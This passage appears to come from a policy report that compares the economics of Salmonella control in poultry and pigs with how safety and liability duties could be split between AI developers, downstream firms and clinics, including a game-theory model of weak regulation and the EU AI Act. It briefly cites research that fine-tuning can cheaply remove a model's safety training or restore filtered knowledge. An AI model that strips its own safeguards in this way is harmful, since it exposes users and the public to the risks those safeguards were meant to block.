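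The researchers assumed that, without the programmes, the rate of illness from each kind of animal would have stayed where it was when that animal's programme began. Those rates followed surges, which might have subsided anyway. The researchers also assumed that laboratories confirm one case in ten. If the figure is one in five, the saving falls to about $17 million, which still covers the programmes' cost. Denmark had far more illness to prevent than Finland, and its result, unlike Finland's, doesn't depend on putting a value on deaths, because the researchers counted only health care and lost work.

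The total also combines very different results for poultry and pigs. If every case costs the same, the fall in illness from chicken and eggs was worth about $21 million a year, roughly five times what the poultry programmes cost to run. The fall in illness from pork was worth about $5 million, less than the pig programme cost.

This calculation may undervalue the pig programme because it counts only illness among Danes, and Denmark exported about 85 per cent of its pork and 75 per cent of its chicken products. The Danish industry paid to make all its meat safer, but much of the health benefit presumably went to people in importing countries.

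### Sweden: what relaxing the rules would save

*Economic Effects of Introducing Alternative Salmonella Control Strategies in Sweden* (Sundström, Wahlström and colleagues, 2014) examines whether Sweden would gain by replacing its programme with a cheaper one like Denmark's or the Netherlands'. It estimates that the switch would save €4–7 million a year in control costs, but that people and cattle would fall ill more often, leaving Sweden €5–105 million a year worse off overall.

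The range is so wide because nobody knows how much illness would increase. The researchers assumed that the rate of infections acquired in Sweden would rise to the Danish or Dutch rate, which they estimated in several ways. They then multiplied the reported cases by 6.75 to allow for people who never see a doctor or whose infection goes unreported. This gave between 6,035 and 57,108 extra illnesses a year. Even the estimate most favourable to dropping the programme showed a loss, so the conclusion that Sweden should keep it is fairly secure.

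However, the study doesn't measure the return on removing Salmonella from poultry. EU law would have required similar poultry controls anyway, so Sundström and colleagues kept their cost the same in every scenario, at about €1.5 million for surveillance and €1.4 million for cleaning up infected farms. The savings came from relaxing the controls on feed, pigs and cattle, but the assumption about illness covered infections from every source. If part of the gap in illness between Sweden and the other two countries comes from chicken and eggs, the study overstates what Sweden would lose by relaxing the other controls.

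The three studies support keeping infection low once a country has achieved it, and the Danish study suggests that a clean-up can also be worth the cost. None of them gives the full cost of a clean-up. Finding the last few infections is also expensive because it takes so many samples.

### Why the results for pigs are mixed

In pigs, early control looks like a less reliable investment. *Salmonella Control Programme of Pig Feeds Is Financially Beneficial in Finland* (Niemi, Heinola and colleagues, 2019) describes an EU-wide analysis that tested five sets of measures in each member state and found that most cost more than they returned. Results from national studies conflict. One Danish study found that special feed could pay for itself in some cases, and another found that it did not. An American study found that farm measures returned less than they cost and that controls during processing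 did better.

Farm measures may also fail to reach the target. In Baptista's simulation of Danish pig production, farm measures alone could not bring contamination below 1 per cent of carcasses. Pig farming lacks some of the advantages that helped with chickens. For example, Danish pig farms keep animals continuously, so farmers have fewer chances to empty and disinfect a building between groups.

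Niemi and colleagues found that relaxing Finland's rules on pig feed would save €0.7–0.9 million a year in prevention and monitoring, but contamination and illness would cost about €30 million more. They used a risk model to assume that the weaker rules would lead to 55 times as many infections in pigs and people, a figure with a wide margin of error.

Only about €6 million of the extra cost came from human illness. Most of the rest came from cleaning farms, replacing pigs and interrupting sales, because Finnish law would still require action whenever someone found Salmonella in pigs. Clean feed is therefore worth more in Finland than in a country that lets infected pigs go to slaughter. If the model is right, preventing the illness alone would justify the feed controls, but a strict rule later in the chain makes them look much more profitable.

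### The American estimates

FSIS estimated benefits of $20.5 million from its 2024 framework, $4.1 million more than the framework's annual cost of $16.4 million.

| Benefit | Central estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Fewer illnesses from chicken | $4.35 million |
| Fewer illnesses from ground turkey | $8.58 million |
| Fewer recalls after outbreaks | $7.56 million |

The prevented illnesses were worth $12.9 million, less than the rule would cost. As in Finland, the benefits exceeded the cost only when avoided recalls were counted. Ground turkey accounted for twice as much of the health benefit as chicken, even though the agency attributes about three times as many illnesses to chicken as to turkey.

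The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2025), a consumer group, supported the rule. It put the cost at no more than $0.0005 per pound of chicken and the illnesses prevented at 765 to 4,300 a year. FSIS estimated that chicken and turkey together cause about 168,000 illnesses a year. The rule's cost was low mainly because it would have changed very little, preventing at most 2.6 per cent of those illnesses.

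Three industry groups commissioned a reply, *Economic Analysis of the FSIS Proposed Salmonella Control Measures*, in which Malone, Schaefer and Thompson (2025) argued that farm measures alone could cost more than $1 billion a year and that retail prices could rise by 5 to 10 per cent. Their figure for farm costs is plausible if every producer adopts the measures. Vaccinating 9.4 billion broilers at 5 to 15 cents each would cost $470 million to $1.4 billion. Training and maintenance at $5,000 to $10,000 for each of about 25,000 farms would add $125 million to $250 million a year, on top of one-off building work.

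But the rule required none of this, as the reply acknowledges. Malone and colleagues expected producers to adopt farm measures anyway to avoid failing the tests at the plant. Some would, but not all, because FSIS expected few lots to fail.

The forecast of a 5 per cent price increase is harder to believe. A billion dollars in farm costs spread over 9.4 billion birds is about 11 cents each, which would be 5 per cent of the price only if a whole chicken sold for around $2. Other costs would have to be several times larger than the farm costs to produce the predicted increase.

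The reply's point about storage is stronger. Plants usually keep fresh chicken for only a few hours, but test results would typically have taken two or three days. A small plant without spare refrigerated space might have had to build or rent some. FSIS was unsure about the holding cost too, estimating it at between $2.1 million and $29.3 million a year.

A full programme would cost far more than the framework. At Finland's cost of just over two cents per bird, it would cost roughly €210 million a year for American broilers, in 2000 prices. That is well below the $2.8 billion that Salmonella from chicken costs the country each year, by the estimate FSIS cites. But the €210 million covers only keeping flocks clean, and American producers would first have to pay to clean them up.

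### Who pays for the chicken

| Country | Who pays for most of the control | What public money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | The broiler industry | Administration, about 2 per cent of the total |
| Denmark | The poultry and pig industries | Part of the start-up costs, and compensation for destroyed breeding flocks |
| Sweden | Farmers, feed mills and food companies | 50–70 per cent of the clean-up on most infected farms, but nothing on broiler farms |
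| United States | Slaughterhouses | Federal inspection and sampling |

Taxpayers contribute most when a programme is new. The Danish government paid for research and compensation at first, then handed nearly all the running costs to industry. It still sets the targets and has access to the test results. The EU helps pay compensation to Danish owners of breeding flocks. Finnish farmers get no government compensation, but most have Salmonella insurance.

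Wegener and colleagues think producers pass the cost on to shoppers. Few shoppers would notice an extra two cents per kilogram. Pricing can also shift more of the cost to the farms with the most Salmonella. Danish slaughterhouses pay 2 per cent less for pigs from herds with a moderate problem and 4 per cent less for pigs from the worst herds.

Finnish law requires a company that sells contaminated feed to compensate the buyer, even if the company was not careless. Niemi and colleagues point out that farmers, meat companies and consumers get most of the benefit, and that feed companies need a way to recover their costs, such as higher prices, insurance or a shared fund.

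Sick people bear more of the cost where control is weaker. The $2.8 billion estimate for the United States includes medical bills, lost work, shortened lives and suffering. Insurers and employers cover some of that, but patients bear the suffering themselves. Counting only what producers and regulators spend therefore understates the cost of the American system.

### Fixing an AI fault once or many times

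Suppose the clinic's base model sometimes invents allergies, and other clinics use products built on the same model. The developer could fix the fault at a cost of D, or each of N clinics could catch the errors at a cost of d. If both remove the same risk, the developer's fix is cheaper when D is less than N × d.

The clinic's cost is mostly doctors' time. If a doctor spends one extra minute checking the model's output for each of 100 patients a day, 250 days a year, that takes about 417 hours, or $50,000 at an assumed $120 an hour. Suppose the developer's fix costs $5 million a year, including the work of repeating it for new versions. The two approaches then cost the same when 100 clinics use the model. With 200 clinics, checking costs $10 million a year, so the developer's fix saves $5 million.

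These numbers are invented, but they show how easily the answer can change. Each row below changes one assumption in the 200-clinic example.

| Change | Cost of the upstream fix | Clinic costs it would save | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $10 million | Upstream |
| Two million harmless users each lose $3 of usefulness | $11 million | $10 million | Downstream |
| Only 20 clinics have the problem, and they know it | $5 million | $1 million | Downstream |
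| Doctors still need three-quarters of the checking time for other faults | $5 million | $2.5 million | Downstream |
| The clinics' products use three different base models, and each needs the fix | $15 million | $10 million | Downstream |

Safety controls can make an AI model less useful, a side effect with no counterpart in Salmonella control. A developer that makes its model more cautious about allergies might also make it less helpful to a novelist or a biology student. Each may lose very little, but the side effects of an upstream fix spread as widely as its benefits, so small losses add up across a popular model's many users.

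When only a few deployments have the hazard, the cost of finding them matters. Finland spent about €308,000 on testing live birds and then heat-treated the meat from only 26 flocks. Treating the meat from all 2,669 flocks at the same price would have cost about €61 million. The 20 affected clinics might be those that scan handwritten letters. Even if every clinic had to test whether it was affected, the downstream approach would still be cheaper as long as the test cost less than $20,000 per clinic.

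The row about checking time follows a rule that Niemi and colleagues used for pig feed. Mills would heat some of the feed even without Salmonella rules, so they counted only the cost that would disappear without the rules. Similarly, an upstream fix saves money downstream only if it lets someone stop doing a task. Doctors who no longer had to look for invented allergies would still have to make sure that the summary described the right patient.

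The two methods are also unlikely to reduce risk by the same amount. Suppose that, without any control, errors would cause $20 million of harm a year across the 200 clinics. If the developer's fix prevents half of it, the total cost is $15 million: $5 million for the fix and $10 million of remaining harm. If the doctors' checks prevent 80 per cent, the total is $14 million: $10 million for the checks and $4 million of remaining harm. The checks are then the better choice, even though they cost more than the fix. But the last section gave reasons to doubt that busy doctors would catch that many errors. If they caught only half, the total would be $20 million, and the developer's fix would be better.

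### What AI safeguards cost

Some of the developer's costs are known, at least as shares of computing. O'Brien and colleagues' filter needs less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model, and Anthropic's newer classifiers need roughly 1 per cent of the computing used to run it.

Only the filter's cost behaves like D in the example, because a developer pays for filtering once per model, however many people use it. The cost of a classifier rises with every request, and refusals also increase with use. At the rate in Anthropic's trial, its classifiers would flag 500,000 queries per billion. If most of those are harmless, the lost usefulness could matter more than the cost of computing.

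Measuring safety costs as a share of computing also leaves out the staff who write the rules, test the safeguards and answer complaints. The clinic's largest cost may never be recorded as safety spending, because an extra minute per patient shows up only as a slightly slower clinic. An estimate of compliance costs based on lawyers' and auditors' invoices would miss it.

The computing figures also don't measure what the safeguards are worth. Kangas and colleagues knew how many Finnish flocks were infected and could estimate the average cost of a case of illness, a few hundred euros. An economist doing the same for the summariser would need to know how often an invented allergy reaches a doctor, how often the doctor acts on it, what happens to the patient, and how many of those cases a fix would prevent. A clinic that logs its doctors' corrections could supply the first number and perhaps the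 second.

Even good logs would not be enough to estimate the value of preventing rare disasters. The value of a filter against biological weapons depends on the chance of an attack that may never happen, so there are no yearly cases to count. Even the Finnish estimate changed a great deal with one death a year. An estimate for the filter would depend almost entirely on a guess about how likely such a rare attack is, though that is no reason to put the value at zero.

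In the same example, the clinics would have to pay the developer for its fix, through the software firms. With 200 clinics, the $5 million fix costs $25,000 per clinic and saves each one $50,000, so any price increase between those two figures would leave both the developer and the clinics better off. A developer that charges for access can collect the money this way, but one that gives away an open-weight model has no price to raise, so the clinics might not get the fix even if each were willing to pay for it.

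## How a rule on one company changes what others do

Companies adjust their safety work to what others in the chain do. A developer that knows the law will make its customers fix a fault has less reason to fix the fault itself. In one economic model, a weak safety rule that applies only to the developer's customers leaves the product less safe than no rule would. The model's assumptions won't always hold, and some poultry buyers have pushed their suppliers to do more safety work. The effect seems to depend on whether the buyer can measure what it receives and refuse it.

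### The cheapest avoider

Courts have traditionally decided who pays for an accident by asking who was at fault. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed asking who could have avoided the accident most cheaply, and making that party pay even if it had not been careless. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he wanted to minimise the total of three kinds of cost. Primary costs are the injuries and what people spend to avoid them. Secondary costs depend on how the loss is spread, since a loss that ruins one person may be bearable when thousands share it. Tertiary costs are the costs of running the system, such as courts and lawyers.

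Under the rule, the answer depends on the hazard. In the earlier example of 200 clinics, the developer is the cheapest avoider of invented allergies because its fix costs half as much as the clinics' checks. For a summary of the wrong patient's record, the cheapest avoider is probably the software firm that built the connection to the records. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly advise lawmakers to look for the actor best positioned to prevent a harm.

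The party best placed to reduce one of Calabresi's three costs can also differ from the party best placed to reduce another. A small clinic may be able to prevent an error at very little expense by asking patients about their allergies, but a single lawsuit could close it, while a large developer could easily absorb the same loss.

### Accidents that two parties can prevent

The simplest case in Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, is an accident that only one party can prevent. Society then wants that party to keep spending on care until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Often, though, two parties can each reduce the risk, and the goal is to minimise

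x + y + p(x, y)L

Here x is what the developer spends on preventing an accident, y is what the clinics spend on preventing it, and L is the loss if it happens. The chance of an accident, p, falls as either party spends more. The first two terms are the cost of prevention, and the last is the expected harm.

Suppose an error would cause $100 million of harm and has a 20 per cent chance of happening if nobody takes care. The developer can halve that chance for $4 million, and so can the clinics.

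| Who takes care | Spending on care (x + y) | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 20% | $20 million | $20 million |
| Only one side | $4 million | 10% | $10 million | $14 million |
| Both | $8 million | 5% | $5 million | $13 million |

The total cost is lowest when both sides take precautions, so it would be a mistake to look for a single cheapest avoider, even if one side's precaution is cheaper. If the developer's precaution cost only $3 million, the total cost would be $13 million if the developer acted alone and $12 million if both sides acted.

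The answer changes if the clinics' checks find only errors that the developer's fix would have removed anyway. Doing both would then cost $8 million and still leave $10 million of expected harm, so only one side should take precautions, and Calabresi's question is the right one to ask.

When the developer and the clinics both need to act, making one side pay for all the harm doesn't work well. If the developer has to compensate every victim in full, the clinics have no financial reason to check anything. Splitting the cost equally doesn't work either, because once the clinics are checking, the developer would have to spend $4 million to prevent another $5 million of harm. It would save only its half, $2.5 million, so it wouldn't spend the money.

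A negligence rule can do better. Suppose the developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, and the clinics pay otherwise. The developer spends $4 million on reasonable care to avoid liability. The clinics then face an expected cost of $10 million in harm if they don't check, or $9 million if they do ($4 million for checking and $5 million in harm), so they check too.

For this to work, a court has to know what reasonable care is. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugboats lacked one at the time, but the court still found its owner at fault, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A court would have much more trouble deciding how much a developer should have spent on training its model not to invent allergies.

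Even when both sides are careful, $5 million of expected harm remains. Courts have usually made one side bear all of it, but *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) finds that sharing it may sometimes be better. One reason is that liability affects how often people do something as well as how carefully they do it. A clinic that never pays for the remaining errors has no financial reason to limit the summariser to patients whose notes are long enough to need it.

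### When a weak rule backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a "specialist", a downstream developer that adapts the first developer's AI for a particular market. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in July 2026. In the simplest version, the regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The developer then raises the product's safety from zero to b0, and the specialist raises it further to b1. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

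With all the cost and revenue constants set to 1 and revenue split equally, the companies earn:

- Developer: b1/2 − b0²
- Specialist: b1/2 − (b1 − b0)²

The squares mean that each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. Neither the safety levels nor the earnings have real-world units.

Without regulation, the specialist receives half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds. The cost per unit of adding a little more is twice the amount it has already added, so it stops at 0.25, where that cost equals the revenue per unit. It adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so the developer faces the same calculation and also stops at 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

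Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the product's current level of 0.5. The developer now knows that the specialist can't sell the product without reaching 0.49. If the developer does nothing, it still receives half of the revenue, 0.245, and has no costs. The specialist also receives 0.245 but spends 0.2401 on doing all the work, which leaves it 0.0049. That is just enough to make selling the product worthwhile, so safety falls to 0.49.

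A lower minimum can reduce safety more than a higher one. A developer that does nothing earns half the specialist's required minimum, which is more than 0.1875 once the minimum is above 0.375. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, but just above that level the developer stops investing and final safety drops by a quarter. The loss shrinks as the minimum approaches 0.5, and any minimum above 0.5 makes the product safer than it was without a rule.

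The model's formulas give these results for several rules:

| Minimum safety required | Developer's level (b0) | Final safety (b1) | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.1900 | 0.0456 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.4142 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
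| Developer 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Under the last rule, each company raises safety by 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives 0.5 in revenue. Both earn a third more than they would without regulation, and the product is twice as safe.

They can't reach that outcome just by promising each other to do more. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist could break its promise, add only 0.25 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The developer would expect this, so it wouldn't go to 0.5. The rule makes both promises believable. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better by not cooperating.

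A strict rule on the specialist alone also raises safety to 1 in this example. But the specialist only breaks even, while the developer earns more than under any other rule in the table. A real specialist might well leave the market. The argument for regulating both companies here is therefore about who pays and whether specialists stay in business, as well as safety.

The news coverage made the result sound broader than it is. *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026) leaves out of its title that, in the model, a weak rule backfires only if it falls mainly on the specialist. Weak rules on the developer alone don't backfire, and many weak rules on the specialist have no effect.

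### How far the result applies

Backfiring is common in the model. In a revised version, Laufer and colleagues let both companies invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that at least one weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever costs follow a similar squared form and both companies would have invested in both qualities without regulation.

A minimum safety level can still backfire if the companies negotiate their shares of the revenue. In Laufer and colleagues' example with a minimum of 0.49, the companies agree to give the developer about 88 per cent of the revenue. The developer then contributes 0.245 instead of nothing, but final safety is still 0.49. The range of minimums that backfire is narrower when the developer's share is small. By the model's formulas, if the developer receives a fifth of the revenue, only minimums between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire.

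The model assumes that buyers pay for safety. That is plausible for the clinic, which would probably pay more for a summariser that lists fewer false allergies. The clinic is much less likely to pay extra for a base model that contains less information about biological weapons. If buyers pay nothing for a kind of safety, companies in the model provide none of it without regulation, so a rule can't reduce it. Backfiring is therefore more of a concern for faults that customers notice than for dangers they ignore.

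The result also depends on there being only one developer and one specialist. If medical software brings in 2 per cent of a developer's revenue, a rule on medical software gives the developer little reason to make its model less safe for everyone else. Competition between developers could help too, because the specialist that earned 0.0049 would earn 0.1875 by switching to a developer that still contributed 0.25. But it could switch only if another suitable model existed and it could tell which was safer. Laufer and colleagues leave competition for future research.

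The model also measures safety on a single scale, so the specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves undone. This is true of some real faults. For example, a software firm can catch some invented drugs with its own filter. But if only the developer can fix a fault, and the regulator tests the finished product for it, the developer can't leave the work to its customer, because the product would fail and neither company would be paid. Free-riding is more likely when the specialist can do the developer's job at a higher cost, or when the regulator doesn't test for the fault. The revised paper also notes that fine-tuning can make an AI model less safe, whereas the specialist in the paper's model can only add to safety.

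Finally, in the model, the specialist always meets the minimum if it sells the product. Real companies can miss hazards, as Greek slaughterhouses did in their own Salmonella tests. If a developer puts less effort into safety because it expects its customers to check, and they check as poorly as those slaughterhouses did, the product could be less safe than the model predicts.

The researchers present the model as an account of one mechanism, not a measurement of any existing law, but it is still a useful warning for people who want to regulate AI mainly by industry. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of the most advanced models, and that developers can't and shouldn't do it alone. This fits the model, which gives the best results when rules apply to both companies.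 But rules for hospitals and banks could do less good than expected if they give developers a reason to do less safety work.

### Restaurants, retailers and their suppliers

Laufer compares AI safety to food safety in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article for Fast Company Middle East. He imagines a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their large suppliers. The suppliers might relax their quality controls because the restaurants would inspect the food anyway. His AI example is software that summarises doctors' notes, much like the clinic's. He argues against asking which single company is best placed to prevent harm, because a rule on one company changes what the others do.

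Some of the poultry evidence suggests that controls at one stage of the supply chain can lead others to do more, rather than free-ride. The Danish retailer that refused local chicken over Salmonella in 1993 gave producers a strong commercial reason to clean up their flocks, though the government was already trying to reduce infection, so it isn't clear how much the retailer achieved alone. Iceland's freezing policy also rewarded farmers for keeping Campylobacter out, even though it applied near the end of the chain. American industry groups predicted a similar effect when they objected that limits at the slaughterhouse would push farms into costly new measures.

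The effect on suppliers seems to depend on what the buyer does with a bad delivery. A supplier can more easily be careless if the restaurant has to clean every ingredient itself than if it tests a sample and sends the whole delivery back when the sample fails. The Danish retailer could take the second approach because it could measure Salmonella and refuse Danish chicken.

The Supreme Beef ruling weakened this kind of pressure. If FSIS had been able to withdraw its inspectors over contamination in the trimmings Supreme Beef bought, the company would have had a strong reason to demand cleaner trimmings or find another supplier.

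The clinic's software firm is in a weaker position than the Danish retailer. It can test a base model on its own cases, but it may not discover a rare fault until after it has built its product. Moving to another model could then mean repeating the fine-tuning and testing. A regulator could help buyers refuse the worst base models by publishing comparable safety tests.

Many American chicken companies control both the farms and the slaughterhouse, so a rule on the slaughterhouse also affects the people who decide how to run the farms. The same is true of an AI developer that sells its own finished product. Free-riding is therefore mainly a problem between separate companies.

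### Contracts and indemnities

A contract could in principle undo the harm in Laufer's example. When the specialist must meet a minimum of 0.49, the developer earns 0.0575 more by contributing nothing than by contributing 0.25, but the specialist would gain 0.1826 if the developer went back to 0.25. If the specialist paid the developer any amount between those two figures on condition that it contributed 0.25, both would be better off and final safety would return to 0.5. An ordinary revenue-sharing agreement doesn't do this, because the developer gets its share whatever it contributes. Laufer and colleagues suggest that more flexible contracts could work better.

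The software firm can't pay for a safer model unless the contract defines "safer" in a way that somebody can check, which is hard to do. A promise to halve invented allergies on an agreed set of test notes would be enforceable, but the developer might then improve the model mainly on those notes. A promise to take reasonable care would cover more faults but be much harder to enforce.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses. If an invented allergy harms a patient, the clinic might compensate the patient and then recover the money from the software firm, which might recover it from the developer. Each company then has a reason to prevent faults, even though the patient sued only the clinic.

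Any step in this chain can fail. The developer may blame the fine-tuning, and the software firm may be unable to prove otherwise. The contract may cap the developer's payment at a small amount, such as a year's fees. A developer with enough bargaining power can even reverse the indemnity, so that its customer has to cover the developer's losses. The cost then stays with the company less able to fix the model.

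The developer and the software firm will readily agree in a contract to prevent losses that they would otherwise have to pay for, but neither has a financial reason to prevent harm to strangers who can't sue them. If the model is open-weight, the developer may also never deal with the firms that use it. The developer can attach a licence to the download, but a licence that disclaims all responsibility passes none of the cost of harm back to the developer.

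Finland's rule that sellers must pay for contaminated feed avoids some of these problems, because the buyer doesn't have to negotiate an indemnity or prove carelessness. But someone still has to show that the feed was contaminated, and a laboratory can show that for Salmonella more easily than an expert can show which company caused an AI error.

### Joint liability and insurance

Liability has little effect on a company that can't pay the damages. In the earlier example, each side could halve the risk for $4 million. Suppose the second precaution is up to a software firm with assets of only $5 million. The precaution would reduce the chance of a $100 million loss from 10 to 5 per cent, which is worth $5 million to society. But the firm can't lose more than its $5 million, so the precaution is worth only $250,000 to it, and it would rather take the risk than spend $4 million.

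Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and the companies then divide the bill. Suppose a patient suffers $1 million of harm, and a court finds the software firm 70 per cent responsible and the developer 30 per cent. If the firm has only $100,000, the developer pays the other $900,000. This rule protects the patient and gives the developer a reason to care what its customers do with the model. But it may make developers refuse small customers, including careful ones, and a developer that has published its model's parameters can't choose its users.

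Requiring insurance is another way to deal with companies that can't pay. If an insurer charged the software firm $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it, the firm would save $1 million overall by taking the $4 million precaution. Insurance could make matters worse if the price were the same for everyone, because being careful wouldn't lower the firm's premium. The insurer therefore has to be able to check what the firm does.

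Insurance can also make people more willing to look for problems. If insurance covers most of the loss of an infected flock, a farmer has less to fear from testing honestly, but also less reason to keep the infection out. An insurer can offset the second effect by paying only farmers who follow hygiene rules, or by having farmers bear part of the loss. An AI insurer could likewise cover the cost of withdrawing a faulty product if the company reported the fault promptly.

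Insurers set prices using past claims, which exist for common errors but not for disasters that have never happened. Insuring nuclear power poses a similar problem. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not only by whether they meet minimum requirements. Good records of that work can make insurance easier to get. An AI insurer could likewise judge a developer by how it tests its models and what it does when a test fails.

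No insurer could cover the worst nuclear accident in full. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can get. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but it doesn't reduce the harm from an accident. It also weakens the incentive to prevent harm, as the software firm's limited assets do, because the company doesn't pay for harm above the cap. A similar cap for AI developers would need to come with direct safety requirements, since their liability would no longer reflect the full harm.

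Nuclear operators also remain liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operator's security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to be similarly responsible when others misuse their systems. If a model runs on the developer's servers, a court could ask whether the developer monitored accounts and acted on warning signs. If the model was downloaded, the court could consider only what the developer did before publishing it.

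## How current law divides the duties

Liability applies after harm has occurred, but legislators can also set each company's duties in advance. The European Union's AI Act does this for the whole supply chain, with separate duties for companies that make models, companies that turn them into products, and organisations that use those products. A new EU directive will also make software companies liable for injuries caused by defects in their products. In the United States, the main state laws on advanced AI cover only the largest developers. In both places, a company that adapts someone else's model often has few safety duties, whereas EU food law makes every business responsible for food safety at its own stage.

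### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is a product built on a model, such as the clinic's summariser. The company that trains the base model is a model provider. The software firm is a system provider because it sells the summariser under its own name. The clinic is a deployer. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the model provider keeps its duties when another company builds a system on the model, unless the provider has explicitly excluded the EU market. In that case, the company that brings the model into the EU as part of its own system takes on those duties.

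| Who | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training data | Since August 2025 for new models, from August 2027 for older ones |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | The same dates |
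| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test and document the system, make human oversight possible | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, monitor it, keep logs | The same dates as for the system's provider |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that model providers must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. The software firm needs this information to warn the clinic about long documents. But providers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A firm that builds on a smaller open model may get only the usage information published with it.

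Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The rules for systems depend mostly on what people use them for. The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include scoring exams, sorting job applications and assisting in robotic surgery. The summariser is high-risk if it legally counts as a medical device that needs outside approval. Otherwise, almost none of the duties for systems apply to the software firm or the clinic.

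The first high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for sensitive uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission can already fine model developers, while most companies that sell high-risk systems have at least another year to prepare. Enforcing the developers' duties first at least avoids the danger Laufer and colleagues described, in which a weak rule on the downstream company lets the developer do less.

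### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else built if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Suppose a hospital started using the summariser to decide which emergency patients to see first. That is a high-risk use, so the hospital would take on the duties to test and document the system. The software firm would have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the summariser into a high-risk system. If the firm's terms did rule that out, the hospital could be left with duties that it can't carry out alone.

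General-purpose models have a separate test. A company that fine-tunes one becomes a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Under the Commission's guidelines, the main sign of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission expects a company that exceeds the threshold to document only its changes and the new training data.

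The Commission wanted most companies to be able to adapt models without a heavy burden. The result is reasonable for the clinic's software firm, which couldn't document a base model it didn't train. But the amount of computing used to adapt a model is a poor measure of danger. In one of the filtering experiments described earlier, restoring a model's missing medical knowledge took about 0.01% of the computing used in the original training, even with added protection. The Commission's threshold is more than 3,000 times higher.

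People can also remove a model's safety training at fairly low cost while keeping most of its abilities, according to research cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). In another study the paper cites, fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened the safeguards. Changes like these would normally fall far below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still interpret the Act differently.

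### The ban on "nudification"

The AI Act also bans a few uses outright. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have covered AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The new rules treat providers and deployers differently (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

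A provider breaks the ban if making such material is the system's purpose. It also breaks the ban if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. The safeguards must also correct reported misuse. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives abuse detection as an example of a safeguard. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

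This division suits a product like Grok. After the events of January 2026, the maker of a similar image tool could hardly argue that it didn't foresee the abuse, and it would have to respond to reports from victims. The developer of an open-weight model that makes such images only after substantial fine-tuning would probably not break the ban, but someone who sold the fine-tuned version as an undressing app would. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photograph falls under other laws.

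The fine can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so an undressing site with sales of €2 million a year would risk at most €140,000. Nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A day is too short to judge a ban, but regulators will have to find ways to block sites that ignore it.

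### Compensation for defective software

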